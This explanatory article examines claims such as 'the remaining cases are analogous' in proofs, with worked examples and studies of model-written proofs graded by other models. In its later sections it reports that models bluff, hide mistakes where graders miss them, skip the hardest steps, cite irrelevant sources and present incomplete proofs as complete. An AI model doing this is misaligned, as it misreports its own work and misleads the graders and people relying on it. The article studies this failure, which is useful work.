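# "The remaining cases are analogous" as an unchecked claim in model-written proofs

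## What does a proof claim when it says the remaining cases are analogous?

In a proof by cases, the writer divides everything a statement covers into cases and proves the statement separately in each. When the cases resemble one another, many writers prove only one and cover the rest with a phrase such as "the remaining cases are analogous", "similarly" or "by symmetry". Language models do this too, often in proofs that another language model will grade, and the claim is sometimes wrong. A skipped case may need its own argument, or the statement may be false in that case.

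The case split is the proof's division into cases. The worked case is the one argued in full, and an omitted case is one named or implied but not argued. A claim of analogy is the sentence given in place of the missing argument.

### Proof by cases

*Proofs with cases*, a section of a University of British Columbia textbook, derives the method from the logical equivalence of "if P or Q, then R" and "if P then R, and if Q then R". So the cases must cover every possibility, and R needs a proof in each. One example shows that n² − 3n + 9 is odd for every integer n. Every integer is even or odd, so two cases are enough. If n = 2k, the expression equals 2(2k² − 3k + 4) + 1, which is odd. If n = 2k + 1, it equals 2(2k² − k + 3) + 1, which is also odd. Other proofs have far more cases. Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four colour theorem (four colours are enough for any map) had about 1,900,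 and a computer checked them.

The textbook counts finding all the cases among the hardest parts of the method. A writer who overlooks a case makes no claim of analogy about it, unlike one who lists the case and calls it analogous without checking, although both mistakes may leave equally large gaps in the proof.

For a very small instance, take two real numbers x and y and the statement

x + y = max(x, y) + min(x, y).

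To prove that x + y = max(x, y) + min(x, y), a writer can consider two cases, x ≥ y and y ≥ x, which overlap harmlessly when x = y. If x ≥ y, then the maximum is x and the minimum is y, so the right-hand side is x + y. The writer then adds, "the case y ≥ x is analogous". A reader who doubts this can swap the letters in that argument. If y ≥ x, then the maximum is y and the minimum is x, so the right-hand side is y + x, which equals x + y. By calling the second case analogous, the writer claims that anyone could write out the missing proof by substituting into the one on the page.

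The library of Mizar, a system for computer-checked proofs, contains this statement with both cases written out. The two cases match line for line, except for the starting assumption and the letter that the minimum equals.

The saving grows with the number of cases. Harrison's *Without Loss of Generality* uses Schur's inequality as an example. It concerns three nonnegative numbers a, b and c, which can be ordered by size in six ways. A typical proof begins "without loss of generality, let a ≤ b ≤ c" and treats only that order, because the inequality is completely symmetric in a, b and c. The phrase, often shortened to WLOG, means that one case is enough because the others reduce to it.

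Harrison sees two ways to read the phrase. It may be shorthand for six nearly identical proofs, of which the writer gives one and leaves five to the reader. Or it may appeal to a general principle by which the special case implies the whole statement without further proofs. Harrison remarks that a writer who meant the first would probably have said that the other cases are similar. In slides for a 2009 talk on the same work, Harrison adds that there can be infinitely many cases, in which case nobody can write them all out. Both readings require some transformation between the cases. *Symmetry-Based Reasoning* (2023), a design for an automated prover, describes it as a symmetry that turns any proof of one case into a proof of the other, though it takes more care to state exactly what such a symmetry must preserve.

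### Same, true for another reason, or false

Small changes to the max-and-min example are enough to break the promise, in two different ways.

A proof that max(x, y) ≥ x might work through the case x ≥ y, where the maximum is x and x ≥ x, and then call the case y ≥ x analogous. But swapping the letters in the first case proves that max(x, y) ≥ y when y ≥ x, which is correct but isn't the required statement. The omitted case needs a different argument, which is that the maximum is now y, and y ≥ x by assumption. The missing argument is one line long here, but in an olympiad problem it might be a page long and might contain the main idea.

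Now suppose the statement is max(x, y) − min(x, y) = x − y. It holds when x ≥ y, by the same reasoning as before. But when x = 1 and y = 2, the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The statement is false in the omitted case, x < y, so adding detail can't repair the proof.

Either the omitted case follows by the same argument as the worked one, or it is true but needs a different argument, or it is false. In all three situations, the written proof consists of a correct worked case and one further sentence. Reading the worked case more carefully does not help to tell them apart.

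When a problem asks for a proof of a known theorem, the theorem holds in every case, so a false case can only occur in something the writer added, such as an intermediate claim. False cases can arise more easily when a problem asks the solver to determine an answer, because the answer may be wrong and may fail in exactly the case the proof omits.

The line between "the same" and "true but needs another argument" is a little blurred. In the textbook's parity example, the plan for even n also works for odd n, but the algebra is different enough that renaming letters in the first calculation will never produce the second. The textbook calls the two cases very similar, and most readers would agree. Elsewhere it proves that if n is not a multiple of 3, then neither is n². After working through n = 3k + 1, it introduces the case n = 3k + 2 with "Similarly" but still writes out the calculation.

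### Why mathematicians accept the sentence

Mathematicians normally consider it good writing to leave out routine steps. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, drew on 95 interviews, nearly all with editors of mathematics journals, and on a collection of referee reports. A proof that included every detail would be too long for other mathematicians to take in. In one of the reports, the referee complains that parts of a paper are too long and suggests that the authors could have shortened it with no loss of rigour.

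The practice depends on someone being answerable for the omitted steps. Greiffenhagen's interviewees agreed that the author is mainly responsible for correctness; one put the author's share at 100% and the referee's at 85%. Referees usually look for the key steps and skip much of what seems plausible, rather than reading line by line. They also check a mathematician with a long record of sound papers less closely than a recent PhD student. A serious error, if discovered, can damage the author's reputation.

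The textbook advises students to work through every case in a rough draft, decide whether the cases are similar enough, and only then leave some of them out of the final version. When a careful author says the remaining cases are analogous, they are in effect reporting that they have already worked through those cases and found them similar enough to omit.

The statement that the remaining cases are analogous is an imperfect report. None of Greiffenhagen's interviewees suggested that authors leave gaps on purpose, but mistakes tend to occur where an author thinks the argument is obvious, because the author would have noticed them elsewhere. Expert readers also disagree about what is obvious. One referee could not understand the proof of "Case 2" of a theorem, the most complicated proof in the paper. Another withdrew an objection in the second round after deciding that Cases 1 to 4 were straightforward.

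Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* explains the philosopher Don Fallis's classification of gaps in proofs. A gap is *enthymematic* if the author knows the steps but hasn't written them down, and *untraversed* if the author has never tried to verify them directly. It is *inferential* if the argument the author has in mind is not a proof. A claim that the remaining cases are analogous can cover any of these gaps. Readers of a human proof generally assume the gap is enthymematic, and the customs that Greiffenhagen describes give them some reason to.

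Fallis classifies what the author did, whereas the three situations above are about the mathematics. An omitted case may truly be the same even if the author never looked at it.

### When a model writes the proof

Those customs do not carry over to a language model. A model can write "the other cases are analogous" whether or not it has worked through those cases. It may have done so in text it generated before the final answer, but a grader that receives only the final proof cannot tell. The model also has no career that would suffer if the result were wrong. The sentence is therefore no evidence that anyone worked through the omitted cases, and a grader has to treat it as an unchecked claim.

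Some grading prompts address this problem. The one in *QED-Nano* (2026), which is about training a small model to prove hard theorems, warns that models "often bluff" and hide mistakes where they are hard to detect. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large study of model-written proofs, has a stricter rule. It instructs models not to skip steps or call them trivial, and if a model does so anyway, the grader should assume that it does not know how to derive the step. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) uses the same rule. A referee who trusts an established author does roughly the opposite and assumes that the author can fill in a skipped step. A grader may not follow the rule even when it is in the prompt.

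All of this concerns capable models. By late 2026, language models solve competition problems and prove new research results. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading models as remarkably proficient at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its US counterpart, the USAMO.

### How a proof gets its score

Most of the evidence comes from one kind of set-up. A model writes a proof for a problem, usually one from an olympiad or a similar competition. The proof is a natural-language proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose, so a program can't check it as it could check every step of a formal proof in a language such as Lean. A second model, the grader, then reads the problem and the proof, looks for errors and gives a score, commonly from 0 to 7.

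In what Ospanov and colleagues call the blind setting, the grader has only the problem and the proof. In their full setting, it also has a reference solution (a proof known to be correct) and a marking scheme, which lists the steps a solution should contain and the points for each. These two documents make a large difference. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's model o3 as a grader. Its scores differed from human experts' scores by an average of 0.96 points when it had both documents and 1.68 points when it had neither.

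Ma and colleagues adopted the competitions' scale of 0 to 7, partly because the competitions use it and partly because a verdict of right or wrong hides too much. In their marking scheme for a USAMO 2025 problem about polynomials, a solution earns one point for reducing the problem to its simplest degree, two for a counting argument, two for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and two for proving that this is impossible if all the roots are real and distinct. The scheme lists "Unjustified WLOG" among the things that earn nothing. The reference solution to the same problem also opens with a WLOG, but it explains in the same sentence that one may consider any k + 1 of the polynomial's roots. So the phrase is acceptable when a reason is given.

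Human markers apply the scale differently. Ospanov and colleagues had two expert annotators mark 48 solutions containing deliberately inserted errors. The annotators gave exactly the same score 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. A one-point difference on a single proof therefore means little, which matters here because some marking instructions take off only one point for a small unproved case.

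The simplest use of the scores is to compare models. Researchers also have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the attempt that the grader rates highest. Ma and colleagues tried this with 16 attempts per problem. The proofs that their best grader picked averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 2.48 for the picks of a simple right-or-wrong grader and 4.62 for the best choice by human scores. Graders that give only a yes or a no need a passing mark. The prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* counts a proof as correct if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points. The score can also serve as the reward in training, so that a model learns to write proofs its grader rates highly. No person reads most of the proofs at that scale, so if the grader accepts a claim of analogy without checking it, the omitted case goes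 unexamined.

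## When can the proof of one case stand for the others?

A reader can check a claim of analogy without writing out the omitted cases. It is enough to show how to turn every instance of an omitted case into an instance of the worked case, and why the result then holds for the original instance.

### The test

Suppose we want to prove Q(x) for every x in some collection, such as all triples of nonnegative numbers. The proof splits the collection into cases C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ and proves Q(x) only for x in C₁. This is enough if, for every other case Cᵢ, there is a map g from Cᵢ into C₁ such that Q(g(x)) implies Q(x) for every x in Cᵢ. Since g(x) lies in C₁, the proof of that case shows that Q(g(x)) is true, and therefore Q(x) is true.

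A reader has to check that g maps into C₁ and that the implication holds in the stated direction. In the earlier false statement, max(x, y) − min(x, y) = x − y, swapping x and y does give an instance of the worked case. But the swap also changes the right-hand side to y − x, so the worked case proves a different equation from the one needed.

Symmetry is the special case in which g only relabels the variables and the relabelled statement is equivalent to the original. In Harrison's general theorem for two numbers, if P(x, y) and P(y, x) are always equivalent, and P(x, y) holds whenever x ≤ y, then P(x, y) holds for all x and y. Harrison's version for three numbers requires checking only two swaps, the first number with the second and the second with the third, because combining them produces all six orders. So a reader who meets "without loss of generality, let a ≤ b ≤ c" can swap a with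 b, then separately b with c, and check whether each new statement is equivalent to the original.

In *Symmetry-Based Reasoning*, each case consists of a goal and everything the prover may assume while proving it. Reassigning the variables must turn the worked case's goal into the omitted case's goal, and each of the worked case's assumptions into one that the omitted case also has. The omitted case may have extra assumptions, since the copied proof can ignore them.

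Some maps move or rescale objects rather than just relabel them. To prove that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, Harrison places one corner at the origin. Each position of that corner is a separate case, so there are infinitely many cases, and g slides the whole triangle. Sliding doesn't change the angles because they depend only on the differences between points. Chen (2014), in *A Brief Introduction to Olympiad Inequalities*, uses rescaling in the same way. If multiplying a, b and c by a positive number k multiplies both sides of an inequality by the same power of k, a proof may assume that a + b + c = 3.

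If Q(x) is true for every x in the omitted cases, any map passes the test, because any statement implies a true one. The map is therefore useful only when someone can verify the implication without proving Q(x) from scratch. If Q(x) is false for even one omitted x, no map passes, so a counterexample refutes the claim of analogy. Failing to find a map, however, may only mean that the omitted case needs its own proof.

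### Repeating an argument without a symmetry

Writers who call the remaining cases analogous often mean only that the same argument would work again. In Alexander Bogomolny's essay *Without Loss of Generality*, the alternatives must lead to exactly the same procedure and result. For the argument to carry over, every step of the worked case must still be justified after the reader substitutes the assumptions and expressions of the omitted case.

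In one solution in Chen's notes, the proof of one case can stand for the other. The problem is to prove, for positive a, b and c, that the sum of (a³ + 5b³)/(3a + b) and its two rotations is at least (3/2)(a² + b² + c²). A rotation here replaces a by b, b by c and c by a. Chen proves that the a³ parts contribute at least a quarter of a² + b² + c², then writes "Similarly" and states that the 5b³ parts contribute at least five quarters of a² + b² + c².

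No relabelling turns a³/(3a + b) into b³/(3a + b), so the justification can't be symmetry. To test the looser reading, let P = a² + b² + c² and R = ab + bc + ca. The first part of the proof rewrites a³/(3a + b) as (a²)²/(3a² + ab). A form of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then shows that the sum of the three fractions is at least P²/(3P + R), which is at least P/4 because R ≤ P. For the other part, b³/(3a + b) equals (b²)²/(b² + 3ab), and the same inequality gives a lower bound of P²/(P + 3R), which is also at least P/4 because R ≤ P. Multiplying by five gives the bound Chen states. Each step is justified the same way in both parts, so "Similarly" is fair.

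Euclid's *Elements* contains a less straightforward example. According to *Case Against Cases* (2015), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, Euclid often proved one case and left the reader to imitate the proof in the others. The post's example is the theorem that, given a triangle ABC, no other point D on the same side of AB as C can match C's distances from both A and B. Euclid proves this only for D outside the triangle, leaving the cases where D is inside it or on an edge unproved.

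In the usual figure for Euclid's case, the segment AD crosses BC. Suppose that AD = AC and BD = BC. Triangle ACD then has two equal sides, so its angles at C and D are equal, and the same goes for triangle BCD. But CB runs inside the angle ACD, which makes angle BCD smaller than angle ACD, and DA runs inside the angle BDC, which makes angle ADC smaller than angle BDC. Together these give

∠BCD < ∠ACD = ∠ADC < ∠BDC,

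although the first and last angles were supposed to be equal.

If D is inside the triangle, the line CD runs between CA and CB, so neither of the angles ACD and BCD contains the other, and the first inequality no longer follows. The theorem is still true but needs a different proof. Equal base angles in a triangle are less than 90 degrees, so angles ADC and BDC would add up to less than 180. But for a point inside the triangle they add up to more than 180, because the three angles around D make 360 and angle ADB is less than 180. If D lies on the edge BC, the proof is simpler than in Euclid's case, since BD is then shorter than BC. A reader who tried to imitate the printed proof would get stuck when D is inside, but only if they looked for the reason behind each inequality.

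The same caution applies to the two halves of an equality. *Direct Proof* (2023), a chapter of a discrete mathematics textbook, shows that two numbers m and n are equal by proving m ≤ n and then n ≤ m, and notes that the two directions can require quite different reasoning. The chapter accepts "without loss of generality" when two cases differ only in the order of an even and an odd term, but it advises beginners to write out all cases, however similar they look.

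### A reduction that works

Let a, b and c be nonnegative numbers with a + b + c = 3. The claim is that

a²b + b²c + c²a ≤ 4.

Replacing (a, b, c) by (b, c, a) turns the left-hand side into b²c + c²a + a²b, which is the same sum in another order, and leaves the condition a + b + c = 3 unchanged. One of the three numbers lies between the other two (or equals one of them), and at most two rotations make that number b, so the proof may assume that b is the middle value. In the test's terms, C₁ contains the triples whose middle value is in second place, and g is whichever rotation puts it there.

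Two orders remain, a ≥ b ≥ c and c ≥ b ≥ a, and rotation cannot turn one into the other. The proof handles them together. In both orders, one of b − a and b − c is at most zero and the other is at least zero, so

c(b − a)(b − c) ≤ 0.

Multiplying out and rearranging gives b²c + c²a ≤ abc + bc². Therefore

a²b + b²c + c²a ≤ a²b + abc + bc² = b(a² + ac + c²) ≤ b(a + c)².

The last step holds because ac is nonnegative. Since a + c = 3 − b, it remains to show that b(3 − b)² ≤ 4, and this follows from the identity

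4 − b(3 − b)² = (4 − b)(b − 1)²,

whose right-hand side can't be negative when b ≤ 3. The bound is the best possible, because a = 2, b = 1, c = 0 gives exactly 4.

Suppose the proof had begun instead with "by symmetry, let a ≥ b ≥ c". The reason would be wrong, even though the line looks like the opening of the proof of Schur's inequality. Rotating the letters in a ≥ b ≥ c gives only three of the six orders, and swapping two letters can change the sum, which is 4 at (2, 1, 0) and 2 at (1, 2, 0).

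The assumption a ≥ b ≥ c is nevertheless harmless here, for a reason that takes a calculation. The problem is a rescaled version of one from the 1999 Canadian Mathematical Olympiad (CMO), on which no contestant received full marks. There the variables x, y and z add up to 1 and the bound is 4/27. The first solution in CMO's *1999 Solutions* (1999) writes f(x, y, z) for x²y + y²z + z²x and uses rotation to make x the largest. It then computes

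f(x, y, z) − f(x, z, y) = (y − z)(x − y)(x − z).

When x is the largest and y ≥ z, the right-hand side is at least zero. So putting the two smaller values in the order y ≥ z never decreases f, and an upper bound on f for that order also holds for the other. Since f is not symmetric under the swap, the bound carries over only from the larger value to the smaller, which is the direction the proof needs.

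The solution then goes one step further and moves the whole of z onto x, replacing (x, y, z) by (x + z, y, 0). The total stays the same, and f increases or stays put, because

f(x + z, y, 0) − f(x, y, z) = z²y + yz(x − y) + xz(y − z) ≥ 0.

After that, only triples with z = 0 are left to bound. The map from (x, y, z) to (x + z, y, 0) passes the test, even though it is not a relabelling and it sends many triples to the same one. The solution introduces all three reductions with "we may assume" or a close variant, but only the rotation follows from the form of the statement. The other two would be unproved claims without the difference formulas.

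### True, but for another reason

The number n⁴ + 4ⁿ is composite for every integer n > 1. If n is even, both terms are even, so their sum is even and greater than 2, and therefore composite. A proof might then continue with "the odd case is similar."

It isn't. For odd n, the first term is odd and the second is even, so the sum is odd and the factor 2 is gone. What works is a factorisation often called Sophie Germain's identity. Let m = 2^((n−1)/2), which is a whole number because n is odd. Then 4ⁿ = 4m⁴, and

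n⁴ + 4m⁴ = (n² + 2m²)² − (2nm)² = (n² + 2m² − 2nm)(n² + 2m² + 2nm).

For n = 3, m is 2 and the two factors are 5 and 29, whose product is 145 = 81 + 64. The proof must also show that neither factor is 1. The smaller one equals (n − m)² + m², and for odd n > 1 the number m is at least 2, so this factor is at least 4. When n = 1, the smaller factor is 1 and the original number is the prime 5, so the odd case needs the condition n > 1.

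Trying a few values would not expose the gap, because the claim holds for every value. Imitating the even case with 5 in place of 2 can also seem to work. If n is odd and not a multiple of 5, then n⁴ leaves remainder 1 on division by 5 and 4ⁿ leaves remainder 4, so 5 divides the sum. Someone who tests n = 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 might conclude that 5 divides the sum for every odd n, just as 2 does for every even n. At n = 5, however, the sum is 1649 = 17 · 97, which 5 does not divide. The odd multiples of 5 still need the factorisation.

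In this example, the worked case takes one line and the omitted case contains all the difficulty. The example also shows what is odd about the test. The map g(n) = n + 1 sends every odd n to an even number, and Q(n + 1) implies Q(n) in the logician's sense, since both are true. But knowing that (n + 1)⁴ + 4ⁿ⁺¹ is even does not help to factor n⁴ + 4ⁿ.

### False in half the orders

For three real numbers, consider the statement

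a²b + b²c + c²a ≥ ab² + bc² + ca².

The left-hand side minus the right-hand side equals (a − b)(b − c)(a − c). If a ≥ b ≥ c, all three factors are at least zero, so the inequality holds. At (3, 2, 1), for instance, it becomes 25 ≥ 23. A writer who began with "without loss of generality, a ≥ b ≥ c" would have a complete and correct proof of this case.

At (3, 1, 2) the left-hand side is 23 and the right-hand side is 25, so the statement is false. Swapping two neighbouring letters reverses the sign of the product, while rotating all three keeps the sign the same. So for three different numbers, the inequality holds in exactly three of the six orders.

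The left-hand side is the same expression as in the bound of 4, with the same rotational symmetry, and a careless proof of either statement could open with the same sentence. A short calculation can justify that opening for the bound, but no calculation can justify it here, because the two proofs have to show different things about the expression. Recognizing the sum is therefore not enough to tell whether assuming an ordering loses generality.

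### Where the claim breaks

The inequality that fails in half the orders is an example of a statement that is cyclic but not symmetric: it survives rotating the letters but not swapping two of them. Chen warns about a subtler version. Muirhead's inequality, a standard theorem about sums over all orderings, gives

2(a³ + b³ + c³) ≥ a²b + a²c + b²c + b²a + c²a + c²b

for positive numbers. The six terms on the right form two rotating groups of three, and it is tempting to halve everything and conclude that a³ + b³ + c³ ≥ a²b + b²c + c²a. That does not follow, because one group could be larger than the other. The halved inequality is true, but it needs its own argument: the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives a³ + a³ + b³ ≥ 3a²b, and adding the two rotated copies finishes the proof. A reader would notice the problem on swapping a and b in a²b + b²c + c²a, which produces a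 different sum. A full ordering such as a ≥ b ≥ c, imposed on terms that run in a circle, is a reason to try the swap.

A proof can also lose its symmetry partway through. *Without loss of generality*, a chapter in an online guide to proofs, shows this with the product of two consecutive integers, which is always even. Call the smaller integer a and the larger one b = a + 1. The writer cannot then add "without loss of generality, a is even", because a is already the smaller integer and may be odd. For the pair 7 and 8, a has to be 7, so the argument does not cover that pair. The two integers were interchangeable before they were named, so the writer could have used a for either the smaller one or the even one, but could not assume it was both. The guide includes the second case, which needs different algebra. It mistakenly expands (2m + 1)(2m + 2) to 4m² + 4m + 2, where the middle term should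 be 6m, though the result is even either way.

To catch this, a reader can list what the proof has already fixed and check whether the next relabelling would change it. Some symmetries can still be used after earlier choices. In another problem in the CMO solutions, the task is to show that among eight different integers between 1 and 17, at least three pairs have the same difference. The solution first puts the integers in increasing order, which rules out any further relabelling. Later it lists two possible patterns of gaps between neighbours "or their reflections". This is still valid because replacing each integer t by 18 − t reverses the pattern of gaps and keeps all the differences between pairs.

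The proof of one case may also fail to cover another when both cases must use the same choice. *Symmetry-Based Reasoning* gives the example of two goals, xz = 1 assuming x ≠ 0 and yz = 1 assuming y ≠ 0, where the prover still has to choose z. Renaming x as y turns the first goal into the second, and each is easy to prove alone. But if x = 1 and y = 2, z would have to be 1 for the first goal and 1/2 for the second. The paper's method therefore excludes symmetries that involve any value the prover has yet to choose. In an ordinary proof, the same problem can arise when the worked case selects a constant and the omitted case reuses it. If the statement requires one constant for all cases, the writer has to show that a single choice works in all of them.

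Boundary values are easy to miss. The Art of Problem Solving page on WLOG points out that a proof can't assume a > b > c if a might equal b or c. Bogomolny's essay makes this kind of assumption, apparently by accident, in a proof that no right triangle has three Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before it) as its sides. The proof assumes without loss of generality that the sides are Fₘ, Fₙ and Fₚ with m < n < p, where Fₘ is the m-th Fibonacci number, and so leaves out equal indices. Then Fₘ + Fₙ ≤ Fₙ₊₁ ≤ Fₚ, so the two shorter sides add up to at most the longest and there is no triangle.

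This leaves out triangles with two equal sides, and the argument fails for some of them. For example, 3, 3 and 5 are Fibonacci numbers and form a triangle. The conclusion still holds because a right triangle with two equal legs has a longest side √2 times as long as a leg, so the three lengths can't all be whole numbers. The missing case takes only one sentence to prove, but it relies on the irrationality of √2, which has nothing to do with the printed proof. When a WLOG assumption contains a strict inequality, a reader should check what happens when two of the values are equal.

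Small values need the same check. *Wlog* (Unruh, 2025) proves in the proof assistant Isabelle that zⁿ = c has exactly n complex solutions when c ≠ 0. The proof begins by assuming without loss of generality that n > 0, and Isabelle requires the user to justify this assumption. When n = 0 and c = 1, every complex number is a solution, so the statement is false on the ordinary reading. It is true in Isabelle only because Isabelle defines the size of an infinite set as 0. A person who copied the assumption into a prose proof and called n = 0 trivial would be wrong.

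A step may be valid in the worked case only because some quantity is positive there, and fail in an omitted case where it is negative. For example, (a − b)u ≥ (a − b)v implies u ≥ v if a > b, but u ≤ v if a < b. *Direct Proof* has an example in which a sign change doesn't affect the result. For every positive integer n, the number 1 + (−1)ⁿ(2n − 1) is a multiple of 4, because it equals 4k when n = 2k and −4k when n = 2k + 1. If the statement said "a nonnegative multiple of 4", the even case would still hold, but the odd case would fail at n = 3, where the value is −4. Harrison notes that rotations and reflections both preserve lengths and angles, but a reflection may change the sign of the cross product of two vectors in space. So "by symmetry, reflect the figure" is safe in a proof about distances but may not be in one about orientation. Readers can check the sign in the omitted case wherever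 the proof multiplies, divides or takes a square root.

Finally, the omitted case may lack an assumption that the worked case used without mentioning it. *Direct Proof* also shows the converse of the statement about multiples of 4, that every multiple of 4, written as 4a, equals 1 + (−1)ⁿ(2n − 1) for some positive integer n. For a > 0 it takes n = 2a. Since n is even, the expression becomes 1 + (2n − 1) = 2n = 4a. If a writer called the case a < 0 analogous, n = 2a would be negative and therefore not allowed, even though every line of the calculation would still be correct. With a = −1, the calculation gives the right value, −4, but uses n = −2. For a < 0 the textbook instead uses n = 1 − 2a, which is odd and positive. For a = −1 this gives n = 3.

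The algebra with n = 2a is correct, so a reader finds the error only by going back to the problem statement and checking that everything the proof constructs is of the required kind. The case a = 0 needs the same check. There, n = 2a gives 0, which is also not allowed, while n = 1 − 2a gives 1, which works. Zero therefore belongs with the negative numbers here, which a writer who splits the cases into "positive, and the rest similarly" would have no reason to expect.

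## How often do model-written proofs skip cases that need their own argument?

No study found so far has counted how often models call an omitted case analogous when it needs its own argument. That would require finding every claim of analogy in a large set of model-written proofs and working out the omitted cases behind each one. Researchers have instead asked referees what was wrong with particular proofs, or sorted failed proofs into wider categories such as incomplete arguments and neglected edge cases. Their results show that models, including strong ones from mid-2026, often pass over the hard part of a proof, but don't measure how often that part is a case dismissed as similar.

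### Detail for the easy parts, a sentence for the hard ones

First Proof is a project run by mathematicians that tests AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) ran four systems on ten problems between 28 May and 1 June 2026. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were programs built by academic teams that call publicly available models. Two of these relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the third, Princeton's Momus, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. One run failed for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions. About 30 experts refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each one.

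The editors judged five solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected 19. Abouzaid and colleagues noticed in the reports that the systems tended to write out routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the most difficult steps. One solution to Problem 9, for example, explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. Sometimes a system wrote that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that do not contain it. In Problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave a long and readable treatment of easy material but wrote only one vague paragraph for the crucial step. The standard arguments it appealed to were not enough to prove the step, and the books and papers it cited had nothing to do with the claim.

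An appeal to standard arguments is less specific than a claim of analogy. The reader has to look for the argument in the literature, whereas with a claim of analogy they can at least try to imitate the case worked on the page.

Momus's solution to Problem 6 comes closest in structure to a misused claim of analogy. The problem concerns a tree (a network without loops) with a whole-number weight at each vertex. The weights define a product a · b for any two whole-number combinations of vertices, with x · x positive whenever x is nonzero. A vertex u is irreducible if it does not equal a + b for any nonzero combinations a and b with a · b ≥ 0. Exactly one vertex has a weight smaller than its number of neighbours, and the task is to prove that some vertex is irreducible.

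Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, who contributed the problem, show that either this unusual vertex is irreducible or the tree has a leaf of weight one. The leaf is easy to deal with. If u has weight one and u = a + b with a · b ≥ 0, then

1 = u · u = a · a + 2(a · b) + b · b ≥ 2,

because a · a and b · b are both positive whole numbers. This is impossible, so the leaf is irreducible. The rest of the proof needs new ideas, and Greene and McCoy put four or five months of work into the problem altogether.

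Momus split its proof into cases, solved an easy one and made no progress on the main difficulty. The three referees found no mathematical errors until the end, where Momus relied on an unjustified claim to conclude that the proof was complete. All three recommended rejection. Abouzaid and colleagues do not mention in their summary that Momus called the other cases similar, so it left out necessary arguments but may not have claimed that they were analogous. The Momus team also reported that technical faults had corrupted parts of the run, so the solution may not show the system at its best.

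In Problem 3, the hard case is easier to identify. The problem takes nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and keeps each one independently with probability p. It asks for which p the kept weights add up to at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. The system from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) correctly showed that this can fail for every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1, and proved that it always holds for those two values. For the hard case, p from 0 to 1/3, the system relied on a lemma that it attributed to the literature, and the referees constructed a counterexample to that lemma.

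Nearly all the difficulty is in this range. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, prove the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that proving it all the way to 1/3 may be about as hard as settling a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. The counterexample refutes the system's argument for this range but not the inequality. The inequality may well hold there, but proving it would require a different argument, which nobody has found.

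Two other rejected solutions used a published result as the worked case and extended it to cases it does not cover, without showing that the extension was valid. In Problem 8, the system led by a team from ETH Zürich needed a general fact about matroids, which are abstract models of linear independence. One of the sources it cited proves the fact only in a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the general fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. In Problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result that holds almost everywhere as though it held everywhere, at what it had called the key point of the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

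In at least five of the 19 rejected solutions, the system wrote that its proof was incomplete, although in one of them it then presented much of the solution as if the proof were complete.

### One gap, several labels

Referees' comments describe individual proofs well but don't establish how often proofs skip cases. To estimate rates, researchers have sorted errors into categories, and an omitted case can fall into several of them.

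*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 245 proof problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 from doctoral qualifying exams and similar sources. An automatic grader trained on about 2,000 expert annotations marked the proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at very high reasoning effort, did best, solving 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of the doctoral ones. The paper then classified the failures of GPT-5.5 and of a weaker open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B.

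| Type of error | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Wrong aim, or a misread problem | 41 | 48 |
| Assumption | Unsupported premises, misapplied theorems | 12 | 17 |
| Reasoning | Unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims, miscalculations | 26 | 81 |
| Structural | Incomplete arguments, wrong references to earlier steps | 2 | 18 |
| Other | | 13 | 13 |
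| All failures | | 94 | 177 |

An omitted case looks like an incomplete argument, which would make it a structural error. If so, omitted cases account for at most 2% of GPT-5.5's failures and 10% of Intern-S2's. But "the odd case is similar" could also count as an unjustified leap, since Kong and colleagues use that label for conclusions that a model states without adequate proof, often with a word such as "clearly". Some omitted cases count as errors of strategy. In Kong and colleagues' example of a misread problem, a model replaced the condition |x| > M with x > M and so left out the behavior as x goes to minus infinity.

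Structural and reasoning errors together make up 28 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures and 99 of Intern-S2's 177. These totals also include circular arguments, miscalculations and other mistakes unrelated to cases, so they are not estimates of how many cases were omitted. The table contains only failures that the automatic grader detected, and in a test on held-out proofs the grader accepted 15% of the invalid ones.

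*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) used finer categories. It tested ten models from late 2024 and the first half of 2025 on 200 problems, ranging from junior high school to undergraduate level, with one attempt per problem. Accuracy ranged from 14% for OpenAI's o1 and an early version of DeepSeek-R1 to 59.5% for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs and gave each failure one or more labels from a list of ten, plus "others".

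At least five of the labels could apply to an omitted case:

- "Wrong division" is for a case split that misses a possibility, or whose cases overlap.
- "Boundary neglect" is for ignoring endpoints and edge cases, as in the proof about Fibonacci triangles that forgot triangles with two equal sides.
- "Over generalization" is for a universal conclusion drawn from a few special cases. Guo and colleagues give the example of checking n = 1, 3 and 5 and then declaring a claim true for all positive integers.
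- "Vague argument" is for relying on intuition or on the word "obvious".
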